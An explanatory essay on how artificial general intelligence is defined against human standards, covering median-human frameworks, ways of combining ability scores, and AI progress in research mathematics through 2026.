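# Median human level and academic mathematician level as milestones for AGI

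## What is AGI, and why is it compared with particular people?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, human-like competence. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies say they aim to build AGI, but researchers have never agreed on how broad or competent a system must be to qualify. Humans are the only general intelligence available for comparison, so most definitions use people as the standard, but they differ on whether to compare AI with anyone at all, the median person, an educated adult or a specialist. An AI well above the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks is called artificial superintelligence (ASI).

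### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote it out of concern that automated weapons production would start an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind, such as in running a mine or piloting an aircraft. Such a machine did not have to be conscious, as long as it could replace the person. Gubrud also made a guess that has held up well, that real systems would probably evolve through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

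Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and it was coined again independently a few years later, as Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy colleagues by implying that their narrower systems weren't real AI. He emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007. The book described AGI without comparing it to people, as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and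 learn to solve new ones.

A research community formed around the term AGI. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel recalled that the first workshop, in 2006, brought out many researchers who had hidden their interest in the subject for fear of looking foolish. The first full conference followed in 2008.

### What the definitions measure

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts the competing definitions of AGI by what each counts as an achievement. This shows that they measure different things, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

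One family of definitions is based on whether a machine can match human cognition. Legg and Goertzel came to describe AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it more precisely as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The paper proposes testing for this with the kinds of tasks psychologists use to measure memory, reasoning, perception and other abilities in people.

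Other definitions of AGI are based on work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of experts have often used a similar term, high-level machine intelligence, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Work is a useful measure because people already pay for it, so its value is on record. But some abilities that most people would count as intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. OpenAI has also come to use "AGI" more loosely. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which its chief executive restated the company's aims in April 2026, keeps AGI as the mission but doesn't define it.

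A third approach measures how efficiently a system learns, rather than how skilled it already is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability to learn, and we can reasonably infer that they could learn much else. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet therefore compares systems that start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, and considers the one that ends up more skilled to be more intelligent.

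Intelligence can be defined without reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts, extracted their common features and turned these into an equation meant to apply to any machine. Roughly, the equation adds up an agent's expected success over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. No computer can calculate that sum exactly, so the equation is more useful as an ideal than as a test.

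Chollet rejects the attempt for a different reason. He argues that a measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to humans are the only range anyone can currently assess meaningfully. He considers human intelligence itself specialised, but still says that comparison with it is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". That seems right in practice, though it doesn't show that the human level is special in nature. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Goertzel calling the human level "an arbitrary point".

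### Generality and performance

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from conflating generality, which is how many kinds of task a system can handle, with performance, which is how well it handles them. Musser illustrates the difference with two examples. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but does little else. The first large language models, programs that produce text, were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task that could be put into words.

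Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do many things that nobody had trained them to do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, because a model that can write code or do mathematics but often gets it wrong is general without being good enough. They classify systems by both generality and performance. They class a calculator as narrow and not AI. They class the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but place it at the lowest level of AI, "Emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. They place no system at the next level, "Competent AGI", which requires performance at or above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks.

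A single level is only a rough summary, since one system can be at different levels on different tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models competent at short essays and simple programming but still weak at other tasks, including mathematics. Researchers therefore often score a system separately on several dimensions of ability, or axes, such as reasoning, memory and perception. They call a system's profile jagged when its scores are far above human level on some axes and below it on others.

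### Three choices in every comparison with humans

Defining AGI by comparison with humans requires choosing which people to use, which tasks to set, and how to combine the results into a verdict. Many definitions leave at least one of these choices open. Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke in September 2026 as though AGI were already here, neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

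| Definition or test | Which people | Which tasks | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "humans", not further specified | economically valuable work | better at most of it |
| High-level machine intelligence | a typical human | human professions | as good at most of them |
| "Competent AGI", from Morris and colleagues | the median of skilled adults | non-physical tasks, including learning new ones | as good at most of them |
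| Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult | ten broad cognitive abilities | ten equal parts added up, with AGI at 100% |
| Burnell and colleagues | a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education | ten cognitive faculties | a separate score for each, compared with the sample |

The choice of people matters because people differ so much. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is too ill-defined to serve as a standard at all, because individuals vary widely in upbringing, education and access to tools. This is a fair objection to the bare phrase "human-level", but it is much weaker once somebody names a group and measures it, since "better than half of this sample on this test" is a definite claim. Different groups still set very different bars. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires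 AGI to beat "the smartest humans" at all cognitive skills.

The median human and the academic mathematician are two standards against which AGI can be compared. Median human level means performance at the 50th percentile of some stated group, either on one task or on every task in a set. Academic mathematician level means the ability to do a research mathematician's work, which includes at least proving new theorems worth publishing. Most of the definitions in the table are closer to the median human level. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also lists a definition that requires original scientific research at the level of human experts, and mathematics is one field in which to look for that ability.

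The choice of tasks has shifted over the years, mostly towards what computers are good at. AGI once meant a machine that could do anything a person could, including make coffee or fix a car, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. When robotics fell behind, many in the field narrowed this to tasks a person can do at a computer, and later to the economically valuable ones. A label such as "mathematics" can also cover very different tasks. The mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' test runs from arithmetic to calculus, so a system can get full marks without ever having proved anything new.

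How the results are combined deserves more attention than it gets, because it can determine whether a system counts as AGI. A system that was perfect on nine of the ten abilities in that test but stored nothing in long-term memory would score 90%. It would pass a rule that requires most abilities but fail one that requires all of them. Real systems can be similarly uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, 57% overall, with all ten points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the ten scores separate, but this leaves them without a single overall score.

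### How developers train language models, and how anyone tests them

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models, which are very large networks of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a model to predict each next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous quantity of text from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right words a little more probable. Musser explains that to predict well, the model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world the text describes. Further training on examples of good answers and on people's ratings turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

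METR's *AGI*, an overview from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes scaling as training with more compute, data and parameters, where compute is the amount of arithmetic the computers perform. People also use the word for letting a finished model do more computation on each question. People still disagree about whether scaling alone can produce AGI.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a later stage of training. The model tries a problem many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, and the algorithm makes the steps behind the accepted attempts more likely in future. No person has to mark the work, so developers can use this method on a vast number of problems. But it needs a reliable check, such as the correct answer to a sum or a set of tests for a computer program. Nobody has a comparable check for good advice or a tactful letter.

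Lean, a programming language, can check mathematical proofs. A mathematician or an AI writes out a theorem and its proof in full formal detail, and a small core program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and results already established. A person still has to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what the mathematician intended, because Lean cannot.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, much like exams. A benchmark is easy to repeat and is the same for everyone who takes it. Comparing a system with people also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated sample of people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues want those people to work under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. They also want the questions kept private, because a model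 whose training text included the answers may score well from memory alone.

In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That year's best models still failed at some tasks that ordinary adults find easy.

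## What does "median human level" mean, and how would one test for it?

The phrase "median human" owes much of its place in the AGI debate to Sam Altman. In August 2022 Reid Hoffman interviewed Altman at a summit held by Greylock, the venture capital firm where Hoffman is a partner. According to Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a summary of the recording, Altman equated AGI with a median human you could hire as a co-worker, able to do anything you'd be happy for a remote co-worker to do. This seems to be his earliest known use of the phrase. He expected progress to continue past that level. In the transcript in Hoffman's *AI for the Next Era*, Altman also predicts that language models will add to scientific knowledge, and that this will surprise experts more than anything else.

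The definition caused little controversy until September 2023, when Elizabeth Weil quoted it in a New York Magazine profile, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). Some readers thought it showed contempt for ordinary workers. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the comparison "a bit offensive". In a Futurism article that The WinePress (2023) reprinted as *Technomaniac Sam Altman Of OpenAI Says He Intends To Replace Normal People*, Mittelstadt also said that the median person seemed "an intentionally vague concept" and that it was a "hugely problematic leap" to go from a machine's performance to its intelligence. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, had no objection to saying that models reach typical human performance, but thought people had good reasons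 to be touchy about the word "intelligence".

The definition is vague because it combines two standards that are far apart, the median person and the person an employer would hire for skilled work. IBTimes UK quotes a longer version, in which the co-worker's abilities include "learning how to go be a doctor" and becoming "a very competent coder". (The article credits a podcast with Lex Fridman, but the wording matches the Greylock interview.) People who qualify as doctors are not a random sample of the population. In *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Miessler points out that the median IQ is 100 by construction, and guesses that a solid programmer, lawyer or scientist needs something more like 120. About 91% of people score below 120.

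PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that in a January 2025 interview Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and preferred a scale of five levels to a yes-or-no judgment of whether a system is AGI.

### Which people?

A median has no value until somebody names the group, and the best-known frameworks for measuring AGI name different ones.

Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults. Their "Competent" level starts at that group's median, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so they would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. That is sensible for writing, but it makes the bar vary from task to task. Hardly anyone can do research in number theory, and those who can are mostly mathematicians. Read literally,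 the definition makes the median skilled adult on that task the median mathematician, so the two milestones coincide there.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the "well-educated adult" as their benchmark. They mean one such person, not the pooled knowledge of all educated people, which no individual has. Full marks in their framework represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything it covers, not just anyone with a degree.

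Burnell and colleagues come closest to a median in the ordinary sense, with their representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school (equivalent to a US high-school diploma). They want to sample widely, but they also want to predict how a system will do in real situations, which often require knowledge from formal education. This requirement excludes a large share of the world's adults, presumably the ones who would score lowest on most of the tests, so the sample's median is higher than humanity's.

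The Survey of Adult Skills shows how much such choices can matter. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, and published the results in 2024. The average numeracy score was 263 points, in the second of five levels. A quarter of adults were at the first level or below. People at the first level can do simple sums with whole numbers or money, but may struggle with problems that take several steps, such as working out a proportion. Only 14% reached the top two levels. National averages ranged from 214 in Chile to 294 in Finland, a gap of more than one and a half levels. A machine that scored 250 would therefore be above the average for adults in Chile but below the average for adults in Finland.

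Specialist training raises the human baseline further. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and tested two groups of people on it. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. People just as highly educated in other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPT-4's best result in the study was 39%, above the non-experts but far below the experts. Both groups would rank near the top for education in any ordinary survey.

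So GPQA's lower baseline is little evidence of how the median adult would score, which is probably no better than guessing. The median of the general population isn't a useful bar for questions like these, because it measures whether people have studied the subject. Median human level makes most sense on tasks that nearly everyone has had a fair chance to learn, such as following a conversation, remembering what happened yesterday, reading a map, or noticing that something in a picture is out of place.

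### What the frameworks test

Morris and colleagues propose a scale and describe what a good set of test tasks would look like, but they leave building the test to others.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists built this theory by giving many different tests to many people and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. Tests whose scores move together presumably draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning or visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major individual intelligence tests now follow this structure.

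Hendrycks and colleagues derive their ten axes from the broad abilities and divide each axis's points among narrower tasks. Many of the tasks are easy for people. One, which tests long-term memory, is to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Another, which tests reasoning, is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which you sort cards by an unstated rule and are told only whether each move was right. To check for hallucination, meaning confident invention, the examiner might ask what strategy won Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right answer is that there was no such campaign.

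Other items are well beyond the median adult. The mathematics examples include finding the value of k for which the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equals 1. The knowledge examples include the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto, a way of posing a standing figure, in ancient sculpture. A graduate in one subject could easily miss the questions from another. Scoring 100% therefore requires unusually broad knowledge, even if no single item needs a specialist.

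In their framework, Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, give examples, and expect graders to use the best tests available at the time, rather than a fixed exam. This keeps the framework from going out of date when models master a particular dataset, but they accept that two careful graders can arrive at different scores. A more serious problem for measuring median human level is that they report no scores from a sample of people, so their results don't show what the median adult would get.

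Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a sample of people on ten faculties. Researchers would first test the system on many tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to the people, and then calculate what percentage of them the system outperforms on each faculty. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as realising that one doesn't know an answer. Executive functions include planning and holding back an impulse. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

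The output is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on any faculty probably struggles with some real situations, one above the median on all ten should do well in many, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. They don't use the sample's best performer as the bar because it is hard to put error margins on a maximum, which a single extraordinary volunteer would change.

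So far this is a plan, and the profiles in the March 2026 paper are of hypothetical systems. The authors say that good tests are missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the existing good tests are public. They are working with academics to build private ones.

The two lists of ten differ in ways that would affect whether a system is judged to have reached median human level. Hendrycks and colleagues make mathematics one of their ten axes, while Burnell and colleagues don't include it among their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues also include speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Neither list gives extra credit for proving new theorems.

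### GPT-4 and GPT-5, axis by axis

Hendrycks and colleagues made the most detailed published attempt to place real systems on such a scale. They scored GPT-5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) out of 10 on each axis.

| Axis | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | half the marks for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | none |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | none |
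| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | half of induction; all of adapting to unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | all of sound; most of vision |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | all four points for avoiding hallucination; some fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | all of visual reasoning and scanning; half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement |
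| Speed | 3 | 3 | everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

These totals are shares of the available points. They are not percentiles, and 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 was ahead of 57% of people.

The 30-point rise came from seven of the ten axes. Reasoning contributed seven points, mathematics and hearing six each, and reading and writing four. Vision also added four, because the version of GPT-4 tested couldn't process images. The other three axes didn't improve in the two years between the models. Neither model could store new experiences for later use, both frequently made things up, and both were slow at, or unable to do, speed tests involving images, sound or a mouse pointer.

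The score treats all zeros alike, though some reflect how companies had built and packaged the models. An AI that can't remember yesterday's conversation may have no mechanism for storing it, in which case one good engineering change could raise the score quickly. Other zeros, such as the one for visual reasoning, seem to reflect tasks the model tried and did badly.

The table's scores date from 2025. The Hendrycks and colleagues website gives totals only for the same two models, so there is no official figure for the systems of late 2026. At least one entry is probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to unstated rules, but the AGI Society cites strong results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires an agent to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments for itself. Adding a point for those results would not give a valid new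 total, because the tasks differ and scores on the other axes may have changed too.

### The median on everything at once

Few people are in the middle on every ability, which matters for any rule that requires a machine to reach the median on all of them.

Suppose ten abilities are independent of one another. A randomly chosen person has a 1 in 2 chance of being above the median on each one, so the chance of being above it on all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

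Real abilities aren't independent. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. So suppose instead that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. One construction gives the exact answer. Draw eleven independent numbers, Z₀, Z₁ and so on up to Z₁₀, from the same normal distribution with variance 1, and let a person's ability on axis i be

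Xᵢ = (Zᵢ − Z₀)/√2.

Dividing by √2 gives each ability a variance of 1. Any two abilities have only Z₀ in common, so their correlation is exactly 0.5. Xᵢ is positive when Zᵢ is larger than Z₀, so all ten abilities are positive only if Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/11, or about 9%.

By symmetry, another 9% of people are below the median on all ten abilities. The remaining 82% are above it on some and below it on others. A system exactly at the median on every ability therefore does at least as well as half of people on each one, but about 91% of people are better than it on at least one of the ten.

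Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the system wouldn't match half of people on all ten at once unless the abilities were perfectly correlated. With the same correlation of 0.5, it would need to be at roughly the 86th percentile on each faculty to do so, and with independent abilities, at the 93rd.

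By the same calculation, ten people in eleven are below the median on at least one of the ten abilities, so most people would fail a test that required the median on all of them. With the same correlations, a test that required only the 10th percentile on every ability would still exclude about 40% of people. It would be odd to conclude that these people lack general intelligence.

A definition of AGI arguably needn't be a test that individual people pass if its purpose is to say when machines could take over the full range of ordinary work. People can specialise around their weaknesses, so someone with a poor sense of direction can avoid becoming a taxi driver, but a machine would have to cover everything that people cover between them. This is a reasonable defence of the strict rule, but it applies to a workforce rather than an individual mind. For a claim about human-like minds, a minimum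 standard on every axis, set well below the median, seems to fit better. GPT-5 would still have failed such a standard, because it scored zero for storing memories, far outside the range of healthy adults.

### Averages and weakest links

The other way to judge a system from its ten scores is to average them, and the choice of average can matter more than the scores. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to the ordinary average that Hendrycks and colleagues use because it lets high scores make up for low ones.

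Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean with exponent p is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Lowering p gives low scores more weight. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. As p falls toward negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

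Suppose a system scores 100% on nine axes and 10% on one. Its arithmetic mean is (900 + 10)/10, or 91%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of 100⁹ × 10, about 79%. The harmonic mean is 10 divided by (9/100 + 1/10), about 53%, and the minimum is 10%. The same system can therefore seem close to the milestone or far from it, depending on how its scores are combined.

Fourati avoids picking one value of p by averaging the results over every p from −1 to 1. The imaginary system gets about 77% by that measure. GPT-5 does much worse because its lowest score is zero.

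| How to combine the ten scores | Nine axes at 100%, one at 10% | GPT-5, according to Fourati |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 91% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 79% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 53% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 10% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 77% | 24% |

Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give. GPT-4 scores 7% on the combined measure, compared with 27% on the arithmetic mean.

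Fourati's basic point is right. Hendrycks and colleagues concede it, comparing a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. The 24% figure is less reliable. A geometric mean multiplies scores together, so the zero in GPT-5's profile should strictly make its mean 0%. Fourati gets 16% by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% instead, on the grounds that no test can distinguish 0% from 1%, gives a geometric mean of about 39%, though the same change would barely affect an ordinary average.

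Dividing the axes more finely also changes the result. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning overall, but Fourati finds that a geometric mean of the five reasoning tasks gives only 19%, or 5% if the tasks are weighted equally, because GPT-5 scored zero on one of them. If abilities are divided finely enough, any person or machine will score zero on at least one.

Fourati supports the 24% by noting that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles, are closer to it than to 58%. Versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. I think this is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved is not a measure of the percentage of human abilities, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different number.

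The measure does show clearly where improvement would matter. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for scoring 30% on long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean rises by only three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. The geometric mean is nearer the truth if memory is a bottleneck for everything else, but the arithmetic mean is nearer if most tasks people want done don't need it. No formula can settle which is the case, because that depends on the tasks.

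### Objections to giving machines tests made for people

Psychologists designed these tests for humans, and they may mislead when given to AI systems, just as an eye chart doesn't measure the eyesight of someone who has memorised it. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that some AI developers "juice" their results by training on material very close to the test. They advise graders to rephrase questions or substitute similar ones and check whether the score holds up. Besides private questions, Burnell and colleagues want outside auditors and several formats for each ability, so that a system can't succeed by exploiting a quirk of multiple choice. These are good remedies for memorised answers, but they do less to correct for differences in practice. A model may have practised a type of puzzle millions of times, while the human volunteers are seeing it for the first time.

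An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to go together, but it is unsafe to infer a machine's untested abilities in the same way. No healthy adult has a profile like GPT-5's, with full marks in mathematics and zero for remembering what happened yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research finding that the abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in their main training, so machines' abilities may also go together, though not necessarily in the same pattern as ours. The practical solution is to test every ability directly and infer as little as possible. Both frameworks more or less do this, which makes the examination much longer.

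Perhaps the axes are wrong. Factor analysis of people finds the ways in which people differ from one another, and machines may vary in quite different ways. Burnell and colleagues grant that some human faculties may turn out to be irrelevant to AI, and that AI already has some with no human equivalent. Language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, so Burnell and colleagues require that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. The same approach is sensible for the other cases, because finding out whether a machine matches people requires testing it on what people do, however it does it. The objection is stronger against using a profile built on these axes to explain or predict how the machine works.

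The hardest problem is whether to test AI systems with their tools, and the frameworks disagree about it. Most AI systems of 2026 come with search engines, files and programs that they can run. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from what surrounds it. They acknowledge the awkward result that the same model then counts as more intelligent when somebody builds better software around it. For example, the AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. Giving the human volunteers the same tools makes the comparison fair but can change what the test measures, since a history quiz with internet access no longer tests memory.

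Hendrycks and colleagues take the stricter view. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses. A model with poor long-term memory can keep a long record of past work in its context window, the text it can consider at one time, but this is expensive, and in their view it breaks down on tasks that build up over days or weeks. A search engine can correct a model's mistakes about public facts without giving it any memory of its own experience. Whether these weaknesses matter depends on what one wants to know. An employer choosing a remote co-worker, as in Altman's definition, would care only whether the work gets done, not whether the co-worker remembers a client's name or looks it up. Someone asking whether a machine has a mind as broad as ours would want to know about its memory. A system could reach "median human level" in the employer's sense years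 before it reaches it in the other.

As Burnell and colleagues state, nobody has yet shown how well the scores predict performance at real work. Researchers have good theoretical reasons to think that a system that can't plan will fail at long projects, but they still have to measure the connection. Until they do, companies need to test a system on the actual job they want it to do. Repeated runs can also give very different results, particularly on long tasks, so a single score close to the human median doesn't establish whether the system is above or below it.

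## What does it take to match an academic mathematician, and has AI done so?

Universities employ mathematicians to discover new mathematics. An exam with an answer key can show that a machine can use the right techniques, but not that it could do this job. The job involves several tasks, in roughly increasing order of difficulty: solving contest problems, answering hard questions whose answers are already known, proving new theorems worth publishing, settling famous open problems, choosing questions worth asking, building theories, and explaining results so that others understand them.

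Individual mathematicians don't go through these steps in order. Most work in one or two specialties, publish theorems that interest a small circle of colleagues and never settle a famous problem, so settling one is a test of matching the best mathematicians. But all mathematicians choose their own questions and explain their results in papers and seminars.

### Problems that somebody has already solved

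At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's strongest secondary-school students work on six problems over two days and must write a proof for each. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. The contest's coordinators marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. The news agency AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on the 2026 problems. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores.

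Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, explained why contest performance is a poor guide to research ability in an interview with Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. The interview took place before the major results of 2026. Contest problems draw on a limited set of techniques, and students have about an hour and a half for each, but research has neither limit. Litt thought professional mathematicians would often take longer over an IMO problem than the best students do. A machine could therefore beat most academics at contests without being able to do their work.

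Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is closer to research. Mathematicians wrote the questions, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. Tier 4, the hardest set, consists of research-level questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. But mathematicians publish proofs, and a model can sometimes reach the right answer by calculation and inspired guesswork without being able to prove it.

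In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, a group of mathematicians posted ten questions they had needed to answer in their own research, along with encrypted answers. They had not published their solutions, so no model could have seen them in training. Entrants had about a week to write proofs before the answers became public.

OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. After hearing from experts, it judged that at least five of them, on problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were probably correct. It had initially thought the same of its attempt at problem 2, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Staff had also interacted with the models by hand, so the result doesn't show what a model could do alone. The mistake over problem 2 matters as much as the score, because an expert can lose hours to a proof that only looks right.

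### New theorems and famous problems

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than n, and the model found arrangements with more pairs than that would allow. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, this was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had tried on a collection of Erdős's problems, not a system built for mathematics. Mathematicians checked and refined the proof before the announcement. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because in October 2025 its researchers had advertised GPT-5's "solutions" to other Erdős problems, several of which were already in the literature.

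By August, AI could prove new theorems cheaply. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that an internal version of Astra found on ten open problems, in fields from coding theory to group theory. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's public prices. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. These results meet the minimum for academic mathematician level, which is to prove new theorems worth publishing, because specialists cared about the questions and a computer checked the proofs.

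The next result was far more famous. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it need not, because it can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that OpenAI released both a Lean proof and a manuscript in ordinary mathematical prose. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem stands because Lean checked it, but that check doesn't guarantee the argument in the manuscript.

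Mathematicians also disputed how much of the credit belonged to people. The same day, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, praised work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on closely related equations (Tao, 2026). Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved that several kinds of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. AI contributed significantly to their proofs, and they had spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form before events forced them to publish early. By November they had proved that flows can break down without any outside force, for the Navier–Stokes equations and, with Matei Coiculescu, for the Euler equations of frictionless flow. AI again did much of the work, and Lean checked both proofs.

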